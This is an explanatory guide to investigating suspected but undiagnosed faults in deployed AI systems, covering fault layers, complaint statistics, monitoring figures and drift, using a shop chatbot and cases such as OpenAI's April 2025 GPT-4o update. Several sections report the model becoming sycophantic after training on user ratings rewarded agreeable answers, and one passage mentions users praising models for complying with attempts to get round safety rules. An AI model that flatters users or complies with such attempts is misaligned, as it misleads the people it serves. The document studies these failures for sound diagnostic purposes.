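# Investigating a deployed AI system when problems are suspected but not yet diagnosed

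## What it means to suspect a fault without knowing the cause

A deployed AI system is a model in live use, together with its instructions, tools, software, hardware, settings and users. The model may hold conversations, write code or predict which patients will fall ill. People who work with it often sense that something is wrong before they can say what. They then have to find out whether they are right and, if so, what is causing the problem.

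Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot, and several of the support staff start saying it has been "worse lately". No alarm has gone off, and the chatbot still answers every customer within seconds. One employee complains of vague replies about deliveries, another of a curt tone, and a third thinks it was always like this. The staff could be reacting to a bad week or to one memorable mistake that they keep retelling, or there could be a fault that affects thousands of customers.

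Large AI companies also get vague complaints. In spring 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about its coding agent to a changed default setting, a software bug and one new line of instructions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad decline.

### The layers where a fault can lie

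The deepest layer is training, which includes the data a model learns from and the rewards that shape it. Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the developer gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them with reward signals such as correctness, safety and user approval, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. A reward can favour behaviour nobody wanted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of users who approve of answers because they are agreeable, whether or not they are correct.

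Training produces the weights, the numbers that people usually mean by "the model". A provider can replace them with a new version or edit them directly. Ezell and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2024), who found that some edits lowered a model's scores on several benchmarks. The shop cannot inspect its provider's training, but it can usually find out which version of the model it is calling, which is one reason to treat training and weights as separate layers.

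Servers then run the weights to produce text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's software considers only the most likely tokens, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. This is called top-p sampling. Faults can enter at the serving stage without any change to the weights, since the same model may run on several kinds of chip and each kind needs its own optimisations. Because the draw is random, a customer can also ask the same question twice and get a good reply and a poor one when nothing is broken.

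The shop itself controls the parts above the servers. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's messages. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and manages its memory. A harness can make a good model fail by leaving out information it needs. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. Tools can also fail because of outdated libraries or limits on how many requests they accept.

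Incoming data, such as customers' messages, retrieved documents, order records and web pages, is another layer. Changes in this data can affect predictive models too. If a hospital laboratory starts reporting a blood value in a new unit, a risk model that uses that value can go wrong for every patient even though no one has changed the model.

Finally, users' habits and expectations change. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it was seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year before. An unchanged system can serve its users worse because they now want something else from it. Staff can also become harder to please.

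Any of these can cause the same symptom, which makes the investigator's job harder. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that personalizes its advice by looking up the customer's order history. When rate limits (caps on the number of requests) block the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. A shop employee who saw only the replies would say that the chatbot had become vague, and would say the same for every row in the table below.

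| Layer | How it could make the shop's replies generic | What else the shop would then expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | The provider's latest training rewarded short, agreeable answers | The change came with a new model version, and the provider's other customers notice it |
| Model weights | The provider swapped in a compressed copy of the model | Unrelated tasks suffer as well |
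| Text generation on the servers | Some requests go to misconfigured machines | Good and bad replies to the same question, depending on the machine |
| System prompt | Someone added an instruction to keep replies brief | A sudden start on the day of the edit, at all hours |
| Harness and tools | The order lookup hits its rate limit | Vague replies cluster in busy hours, in sessions with a failed lookup |
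| Incoming data | Orders with a new courier arrive with an empty status field | Only that courier's customers get vague replies |
| Users | Customers now ask things that no order record can answer | Last month's questions, asked again, still get good answers |

The boundaries between these categories are a bit arbitrary. A badly chosen reward, for example, could count as a flaw in the system or in how someone defined the task. Ezell and colleagues advise picking whichever category helps most in finding a fix.

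### Symptom, signal, hypothesis and cause

So far the shop's staff have reported only a vague impression. O'Reilly's *Methodological Debugging*, a text for engineers who keep online services running, rejects the complaint "it's slow" for the same vagueness and asks instead for a method of measurement and an expected result.

A symptom is an observed problem, stated without a cause. "Replies to delivery questions no longer mention the customer's order" is a symptom, but "The new model is worse" is not, because it attributes the problem to the model.

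A signal is a pattern in the evidence that ordinary variation does not easily explain. Suppose the shop finds that 90% of replies to delivery questions cited the order in February and 70% do now. If the weekly figure had stayed between 88% and 92% all winter, the drop is a signal. If it had ranged between 65% and 95%, the drop may be ordinary variation.

A hypothesis is a claim about what is wrong, where and why, precise enough that an observation could refute it. For example, one hypothesis might be that the order lookup has been refusing requests at busy times since 3 March, and the chatbot answers without the order. A rival hypothesis explains the same symptom but predicts something different. It might be that a line about brevity, which a manager added to the system prompt on 5 March, is making the chatbot leave out details that it has. If the lookup is the only cause, sessions with a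 successful lookup should look as they did in February, but if the brevity line is the cause, they should look worse.

A cause is harder to pin down, since every cause has causes of its own. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter by Google's reliability engineers, defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way, and says one event may have several. It also notes that the same problem can be a symptom to one person and a cause to another. Slow reads are a symptom to the people who run a database, but a cause to those who run the slow website that depends on it. Similarly, refused lookups would be a cause for the shop's chatbot team but a symptom for the team that runs the order database, perhaps of a new sales report that uses up the request quota every afternoon.

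Some statements, such as "it misunderstood the customer", sound like causes but only describe symptoms. Ezell and colleagues class such failures as "cognitive errors", meaning visible flaws in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses or acts. They state that the term does not imply a human-like mind, and that these errors arise from factors in the system and its surroundings. A team that stops at "the model got confused" has described the symptom more precisely but still has to look for the cause.

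Whether something counts as a signal depends on chance, and the usual measure of chance is the p-value. It is the probability, under a stated statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose one reply in twenty is poor in normal times, independently of the others, and an employee reads twenty replies and finds three poor ones. If nothing has changed, the probability of three or more is

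1 − (0.95²⁰ + 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ + 190 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁸) ≈ 0.075.

That 7.5% is the p-value. Its calculation assumes that the chatbot is fine, so it is not the probability that the chatbot is fine. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists six principles from the American Statistical Association, including that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or the size or importance of an effect. In practice, if forty employees each read twenty replies in a normal week, we should expect about three of them to find that many poor ones, and those three are the employees who will report a problem.

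### How this differs from monitoring, evaluation and incident response

Monitoring means watching measures that someone chose in advance, such as response times, error counts or the share of customers who ask for a human. It works well for failures that someone foresaw. Google's engineers say that, outside narrow security audits, an alert should never go off merely because "something seems a bit weird", since staff who get too many alerts begin to ignore them. This is sound advice, but it means that a concern like the shop's won't trigger an alert, so a person has to raise it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites Yan and colleagues' finding that humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services.

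An evaluation is a test designed to answer a question chosen in advance, such as how many of 500 coding problems a model solves or how often it refuses a harmless request. Developers run many evaluations before a release, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that these cover the failures people anticipated. The shop does not yet have a question to test, and finding one is a good part of the investigation.

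Later evidence relies on two kinds of live comparison, A/B tests and canary releases. In an A/B test, the operator gives some users one version and similar users another, ideally at random, and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A canary release is a safety check on a change. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The two methods look similar, but an A/B test can take days to gather enough data, according to *Canary Release*, an article on software practice, whereas operators want a canary rollout to finish in minutes or hours. A check that short can easily miss a slow decline in the quality of answers.

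Incident response begins when harm is evident. Sidhu and colleagues note that both the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets policy standards, and the EU's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has already occurred and leave out near misses. Incident response also has different priorities. In a major outage, Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers to get the service working as well as it can before looking for the cause, and to save the logs for later. As far as anyone knows, the shop is not facing an emergency like that. If its chatbot turned out to be giving customers other people's addresses, that would be an emergency, and the inquiry into vague replies would have to wait.

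### The order of work

Google's engineers treat troubleshooting as an application of the scientific method. They use observations and their knowledge of how the system works to propose possible causes, test them, and repeat. To investigate a suspected fault in an AI system, a team judges whether the concern deserves the effort, gathers the records, states rival hypotheses, tests them, acts, and revises. The outcome of almost any step can send the team back to an earlier one.

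In the shop's case, the count of replies fell from 90% to 70%, which shows that the concern is worth pursuing. The team then collects the chat logs, the record of recent changes and the errors from the order lookup. These match the three kinds of information that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping: activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. The team is lucky to find a clue in the lookup errors. Requests almost never failed in February, but now they fail in 12% of the sessions where customers ask about a delivery.

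The failed lookups explain only part of the drop, though many teams would raise the request quota and close the case at this point. If 12% of sessions lose the order and the other 88% behave as before, the share of replies that cite it should be 0.88 × 90%, or about 79%. The observed share is 70%, so something else accounts for the other nine points. When the team looks only at sessions with a successful lookup, it finds a share of about 80%, compared with 90% in February. The team therefore fixes the quota and returns to its list of hypotheses, which still includes the line about brevity. An A/B test with and without that line would be a reasonable next step.

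Google's engineers acknowledge that real troubleshooting is never as clean as their diagram of it, and that in live systems they can often find only probable causes, because several factors may act together and nobody can safely recreate the failure. O'Reilly's text also advises revisiting triage, the early decision about how much a problem matters, whenever new data arrive. OpenAI had to do this with an odd verbal habit in its models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that the company measured the habit in November 2025 and did not find it especially alarming, then opened a second analysis some months later, after a new model had made the habit much more conspicuous.

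## Deciding whether scattered complaints point to a real fault

Someone has to decide early and on poor evidence whether to investigate the staff's complaints about the shop's chatbot. Anthropic faced the same decision about its coding agent in 2026, when the first reports looked much like normal variation in user feedback. Complaints are hard to interpret because they depend on the people complaining as well as on the system.

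### Who complains

Most users never rate an answer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier work that puts the share who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down at 1–3%. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks, and found ratings on only about 200 of some 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. They then had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up message. About 7% of turns showed a negative mood and 1% a positive one, so the chat logs held roughly 13 times as much feedback as the buttons collected. The model agreed with two of the researchers on 75% of a sample they labelled by hand. Mood shows only what the user thinks of an answer, and a developer can be annoyed by a correct reply or happy with a subtly wrong one.

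People who complain in public are not typical users. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and notes that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o, at least 30.5% of the complaints about GPT-5 in the following week involved emotional support from the chatbot or attachment to it. OpenAI's own research found that such conversations make up under 2% of use. The forum is a poor guide to what most people do with ChatGPT, but it did show that the change had greatly upset a small group.

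Publicity also increases complaints. The forum averaged 700 posts a day that week, against 125 over the whole three years. Some of the increase was a reaction to a real change, and some was probably people joining in, but a count of posts can't separate the two. On a smaller scale, if a manager at the shop asks at Monday's meeting whether anyone else has noticed vague replies, reports will go up that week even if the replies haven't changed.

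Complaints usually lack a denominator too, meaning the number of people who could have complained. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out what a team can still learn if it knows the make-up of its users. Suppose customers of the shop's new courier send 20% of delivery questions but 35% of the complaints. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75, and that factor is a product:

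share of complaints ÷ share of customers = relative risk × relative readiness to complain

Relative risk is how often the group gets bad replies compared with the average customer. Relative readiness is how many complaints the group makes per bad reply, also compared with the average. The group's complaint rate is 1.75 times the average, so if the shop assumes that these customers complain at most 1.25 times as readily as average, their relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, meaning they get bad replies at least 40% more often. But if the courier's emails invite people to complain and readiness is 1.75, the relative risk is 1 and the group gets bad replies no more often than average. The team can't tell from the complaints alone which assumption is right, so it has to defend its choice on other grounds.

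### Rising standards and faults that people like

Users who say a chatbot has got worse may have become used to better ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". They kept 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

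Voters who did choose a winner picked the stronger model just as often at the end of 2024 as at the start. Individual voters also became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. The public data don't include the text of the questions, so people may have asked harder things in ways that the researchers' difficulty labels missed, although the rise also appeared on short, easy English questions. I wouldn't expect the shop's customers to grow pickier at the same speed as people who compare models for fun.

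Some complaints of decline are right. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than in March. To tell a real decline from rising standards, they also judge something that has not changed. When they estimated each month's drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average trend for a fixed model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The shop can do a simpler version of this by mixing February's replies with this week's replies to similar questions, hiding the dates and asking staff which ones are acceptable. If staff reject the February replies as often as this week's, their standards have probably risen.

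Other faults draw no complaints because people enjoy them, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working well. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic model, one that flatters and agrees too much, about 9% higher in quality. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied what earned praise in Chatbot Arena logs and found many attempts to get round a model's safety rules in which users praised the model for complying. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that audits based on users' bad experiences can miss harms that come from how people interact with a personalised system.

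### What a useful report contains

Users find problems that developers miss, as *WeAudit* (2025) notes, citing many earlier studies, but their reports often leave out what an investigator needs. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Of these details, most forms ask only for the model's name. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Longer forms make reports easier to sort but discourage people from submitting them. The researchers' own form has six required fields, and the rest are optional.

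"The bot is useless lately" gives the shop's team nothing to check. Compare this report:

> On Tuesday 10 March at 16:20, a logged-in customer with an open order typed "Where is my parcel?" in the website chat. The reply was "Deliveries usually take three to five working days", but it should have given the order status. I asked the same question five times from a test account that afternoon and got the general answer three times. On Wednesday morning I asked five more times and got the order status every time.

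The team can look up which version was running at 16:20, find the session in the logs, and send the same question again. The expected answer shows that the employee is reporting missing information and isn't just objecting to the tone. Three failures in five attempts are better evidence than a single poor reply, which can happen by chance. The difference between afternoon and morning is a reason to look at busy hours, although five attempts at each time are too few to rely on.

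Researchers disagree about how useful a user's correction is. Liu and colleagues found that training models on what dissatisfied users had written helped on short questions but not on long, complex ones. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the usual way of scoring such experiments hides the benefit. They planted errors in good answers, such as a database command that deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A small model asked to improve the answers fixed 42.7% of the errors on its own and 77.9% with feedback about them. In a test using feedback from real conversations, the figures were 26% and 53%, but these are rough because the automatic check agreed poorly with human reviewers.

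The researchers then picked out the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A strong language model that compared the two revisions preferred the fixed one in just 34% to 54% of cases, which is a warning for any team planning to use a language model to sort valid complaints from invalid ones. Some complaints are just personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should have been vegan. In the real conversations, a model judged 47.9% of the feedback relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

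### Forty complaints a week, then fifty-five

Suppose the shop gets 40 complaints about its chatbot in an average week, and one week brings 55. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The standard deviation is √40 ≈ 6.3, and the week is

(55 − 40) / 6.3 ≈ 2.4

standard deviations above average. The probability of 55 or more in a given week is then about 1.4%. That sounds like a reason to act, but the shop watches the count every week, and in a year of 52 normal weeks the chance of at least one like this is 1 − 0.986⁵² ≈ 52%.

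In practice, complaints come in clumps. One angry customer writes four times, or one late lorry leads to complaints from a whole town. The shop can measure this clumping by calculating the variance of past weekly counts. If the variance is 120, three times the Poisson value of 40, the standard deviation is √120 ≈ 11.0, and a week with 55 complaints is only 15 / 11.0 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations above average. We should expect a week that bad about one time in ten. The team should also check how busy the chatbot was. If it handled 8,000 chats in a usual week and 11,000 in this one, the complaint rate was 0.5% both times, and the extra chats account for the extra complaints.

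Several bad weeks in a row would be stronger evidence of a fault than one. Four weeks of 55 complaints make 220, against an expected 160. With a variance of 120 a week, the standard deviation of the four-week total is √480 ≈ 21.9, so the excess is 2.7 standard deviations. This assumes that one week's complaints don't cause the next week's, which is false if customers are encouraging each other to complain.

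Reading the 55 complaints may be quicker than waiting. Suppose two a week normally mention that the chatbot ignored the customer's order, and this week twelve do. The Poisson probability of twelve or more is less than one in 700,000. Even if the team sorted the complaints into thirty kinds and picked the most striking, the chance of seeing something this extreme would be about one in 24,000. These probabilities shouldn't be taken literally, because these complaints clump too. Even so, the rise to twelve clearly points to a real fault, while the total of 55 was ambiguous.

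### When to open a case

How sure the team needs to be depends on what it would do next. Suppose half a day of reading logs costs $200 and would find the fault if there is one, while a fault that nobody looks for would cost the shop $4,000 in lost customers. The half day is worth it if the chance of a real fault is above 200 / 4,000 = 5%. Taking three engineers off other work for a fortnight is worth it only if a fault is much more likely, so it makes sense to start with a small investigation.

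Reacting to noise wastes time and can leave useless changes in the system. An unusually bad week tends to be followed by a more normal one whatever anyone does. If the team rewrites the system prompt after the week with 55 complaints and the count falls back to 40, it will probably credit the rewrite. The new instruction then stays in the prompt, and the team has one more change to consider when it investigates a real fault.

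I would open a case if complaints persist for several weeks, or if several people describe the same specific failure without having heard it from each other. Three employees who read the same chat thread count as one witness. If the failure is severe, such as the chatbot giving out another customer's address, one credible report is enough.

A problem that grows slowly is easy to overlook because no single week stands out. Dai, Garcia and colleagues built a monitoring method that tracks topics in forum posts and limits false alarms no matter how often someone checks the results. When they ran it on past posts, they found that it could have flagged growing emotional engagement with ChatGPT by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. The researchers already knew what had happened later, so the result doesn't show how useful the alert would have seemed at the time.

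### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders started getting puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). These people were delighted, so nobody would have counted their emails as complaints. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but OpenAI's investigators were searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company was not yet scanning conversations for signs of distress.

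Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing an update that combined changes to memory, fresher data and better use of feedback, including an extra training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment afterwards was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more bluntly that OpenAI's teams found training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

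Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations and A/B test generally looked good. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because overruling a vague unease is more excusable than overruling people who had named the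 fault.

OpenAI decided to launch the ChatGPT update because users in the test had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model fell short. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) that Altman announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow later that day.

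OpenAI went back to a late-March release called GG, which had problems of its own. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the behaviour but did not restore a healthy baseline.

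The loudest users hated the update, but those in the A/B test had liked it, so counting unhappy users would not have settled whether it was faulty. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, provided a standard other than popularity. It explicitly discourages sycophancy, so anyone could check the answers users were posting against it.

### Should a doubt be enough to stop a launch?

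OpenAI concluded that it should block launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, likewise said the company's biggest miss was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule its testers.

But testers' doubts are often wrong. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will object to 8 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so about 23% of their doubts (8 out of 35) will be justified. These rates are invented, because OpenAI's account doesn't say how often its testers have objected to updates that turned out fine. The company drew its lesson from one case, which people remember because the testers were right.

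I still think OpenAI is mostly right, if blocking an update means delaying it. A 23% chance of a serious fault is high for a product with 500 million weekly users, but a permanent veto would throw away 27 good updates to stop 8 bad ones. A week's delay would give testers time to say what feels off and somebody time to build a test for it. This was feasible in April 2025 because tests for sycophancy already existed.

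The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings it uses to judge A/B tests. A good score could mean the answers had become more helpful or merely more flattering. If the testers had instead worried that the model was getting worse at arithmetic, good scores on a broad set of new arithmetic problems would have been a fair reason to launch anyway.

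## What monitoring figures show and what they hide

OpenAI's good scores before the GPT-4o launch measured how much users liked the answers, which was not quite what the company needed to know. Most monitoring figures have a similar weakness. The shop wants to know whether customers get correct, useful replies, but it can't check every chat, so it records things that are easier to count and hopes they correlate with good replies.

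| Figure | What it stands in for | How it can look fine while replies are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Whether the software works | A vague reply causes no error |
| Latency (time to reply) | Whether customers have to wait | Generic replies come faster because they skip the order lookup |
| Usage (chats per day) | Whether customers find the chatbot useful | Customers who got no answer ask again, so the count rises |
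| Retention (share of users who return) | Whether customers are satisfied | Customers have no other way to reach the shop |
| Quality scores, from users or a language model | Whether replies are good | Polite, generic replies score well |
| Outcomes, such as chats that end without a human agent | Whether the problem got solved | Customers give up |

Some of these figures can even improve as the chatbot gets worse. Retention also reacts slowly, and people leave for many reasons, so linking a change in retention to a fault requires a statistical model. OpenAI tried this for its coding agent Codex.

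The US standards agency NIST held workshops on monitoring in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report that participants often found it unclear what to monitor and asked whether anyone had established baselines. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if the chatbot team's bonus depends on chats that end without a human agent, someone is likely to make the "talk to a person" button harder to find.

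### Small faults in large totals

Suppose 10% of the chatbot's replies normally fail, and a fault doubles that rate to 20% for the 1% of customers who write in Portuguese. The overall failure rate becomes

0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 20% = 10.1%.

Portuguese speakers now get twice as many bad replies, but the total has moved by a tenth of a percentage point.

A standard formula gives the amount of traffic a team needs to detect such a change. To compare the failure rates of two equally large groups, such as requests from before and after a certain date, each group needs about

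n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

requests, where p is the average of the two failure rates and d is the difference between them. With that many, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d (statisticians call this 80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The 15.7 comes from those two choices, as 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)².

For all chats together, p is about 0.10 and d is 0.001, so each group needs about 1.4 million chats. The shop handles 8,000 chats a week and would need more than three years to collect that many. For Portuguese chats alone, p is 0.15 and d is 0.10, so each group needs about 200 chats. The shop handles 80 of these a week and would collect 200 in two and a half weeks.

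A provider with hundreds of millions of users can collect 1.4 million requests very quickly, but the overall failure rate is still a poor way to find a fault. Weekends, school holidays and a competitor's outage can easily move it by more than a tenth of a percentage point. With that much traffic, nearly every such change is statistically significant, and the team can't tell which ones came from a fault.

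The figure of 200 applies only if the team chose Portuguese in advance. A team that checks every language, device and software version has to correct for the number of comparisons. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, and repeated messages from one customer are not.

Averages hide delays. If every reply takes 2 seconds and then 2% of replies start taking 30 seconds, the mean rises only to about 2.6 seconds and the median stays at 2. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of replies arrive, rises to 30 seconds.

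The same thing happens with predictive models. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital and is right for 85% of patients in one hospital and 83% in another. If the whole loss falls on a tenth of the patients, accuracy for those patients has dropped from 85% to 65%, even though the overall difference may look too small to investigate.

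### When the mix changes

A total can also move when nothing has happened to the system. Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of delivery questions correctly and 70% of questions about returns. In December, 80% of questions are about deliveries, and in January people send back their presents and the split becomes 50/50:

December: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

January: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

Accuracy fell by six points, although the chatbot is as good at each kind of question as before. The shop can check this by weighting January's accuracy rates by December's mix of questions. That gives 86% again, so the change of mix explains the whole drop. More customers are getting wrong answers, but improving the answers about returns would help them, while restoring an earlier version would not.

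Often the mix of questions and the accuracy rates change at the same time. Suppose January's rates were 88% for deliveries and 66% for returns, which makes the total 77%. Singh and colleagues split such a drop by changing one thing at a time. Moving to the new mix at the old rates takes accuracy from 86% to 80%, so six points come from the mix. Then moving to the new rates takes it from 80% to 77%, so three points come from worse answers. If the team changes the rates first, it attributes 2.4 points to worse answers and 6.6 to the mix. Either order is valid, but the team should use the same one each time.

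A change in the mix can also hide a decline. If the split moves back from 50/50 to 80/20 while both rates fall by three points, to 87% and 67%, the total still rises from 80% to 83%.

This method depends on the questions within each group staying about equally hard over time. If January's questions about returns are harder than December's, perhaps because more of them involve gifts without a receipt, the team will mistake the change in questions for a worse chatbot.

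Singh and colleagues' method, SHIFT, searches for the affected groups. An expert first sets the smallest group and the smallest loss in performance that matter, so that trivial changes don't set off alarms. SHIFT then tests whether any group above that size has lost more than that amount, separately for changes in the mix and changes in outcomes. If so, it tests whether a change in just a few variables, such as how doctors record a disease, could explain the loss. It flags every explanation the data don't rule out, so a small dataset can leave a long list. A person still has to find the real cause.

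If the operator replaces the model at the same time, the new model may also have contributed to the change. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method for this case that separates the effect of the new model from the effects of new inputs and overfitting (when a model does better on its training data than on fresh data). The method puts an upper limit on the total change, so its terms show where a large change could come from, but not exactly how much each source contributed.

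### Three kinds of drift, and an alarm

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers.

**Input drift**, or covariate shift, means the inputs change while the correct answer to any given input stays the same. January's questions about returns are an example. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which deals with models that score borrowers, explains that a sound model can get worse this way because it now scores people who were rare in its training data.

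In **concept drift**, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the correct answer to "Can I send this back after three weeks?" changes from yes to no.

**Label drift** is a change in how common some outcomes are. Suppose a hospital model catches 60% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 70 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the model raises 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones, so 31% of its alerts are right (its positive predictive value). If only 35 in 1,000 have the disease, that share falls to 18% at the same rates, and nurses will probably complain that the model has got worse.

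One common way to look for input drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a number. The shop could apply it to the length of customers' messages:

1. Draw 500 messages at random from February and 500 from this week, and count the words in each.
2. For every length, work out the share of messages in each sample that are that long or shorter.
3. Find the length at which the two shares differ most. Suppose 40% of February's messages have twelve words or fewer, compared with 52% of this week's. The largest gap is then 0.12.
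4. Compare the gap with the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate, which for two samples of size n is about 1.36 × √(2/n). With n = 500 this is 0.086.
5. The gap exceeds the limit, so the test raises an alarm.

The alarm means message lengths have probably changed. Perhaps the shop put the chat button in its phone app, where people type less, and the replies are as good as ever. The test would raise the same kind of alarm if a hospital laboratory switched units, and in that case the model's predictions could be badly wrong. Someone has to find out what changed and then check whether the model's output got worse.

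With 50,000 messages in each sample, the limit falls to 0.0086, so a difference of less than one percentage point is enough to trigger an alarm. The test can also miss a serious fault. The new return period changes which answers are correct without changing the questions, and a fault that affects 1% of customers barely changes any distribution.

### Outcomes that come late, or that the model alters

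Someone at the shop can judge a reply as soon as they read it. But if a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, nobody can be sure it was wrong until the 30 days are over. Rao and colleagues cite Dolin and colleagues, who note that correct outcomes for deployed models are often late, expensive to obtain or missing.

Recent figures are distorted when outcomes take weeks to appear. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. It checks the model on 31 March and counts everyone who hasn't come back as not readmitted. Patients who left on 25 March have had only six days to return, so the model will seem to have predicted too many readmissions in late March. The same error would affect the latest weeks of any report. The hospital can avoid it by scoring only patients who left by 1 March, but then its newest reliable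 figure is a month old.

A model is harder to judge when its predictions change what happens. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), points out that such a model looks worse the more harm it prevents. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient and the treatment works, the predicted illness never occurs, and the record shows a false alarm.

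A model's measured performance can fall when doctors act on its alerts, even if its predictions stay the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would fall ill without the model, and it flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. Its positive predictive value is 60/150 = 40% and its sensitivity is 60/100 = 60%. If doctors treat everyone flagged and prevent half of those 60 illnesses, the records show 30 sick patients among the 150 flagged and 70 overall. The measured positive predictive value falls to 30/150 = 20% and the measured sensitivity to 30/70 ≈ 43%.

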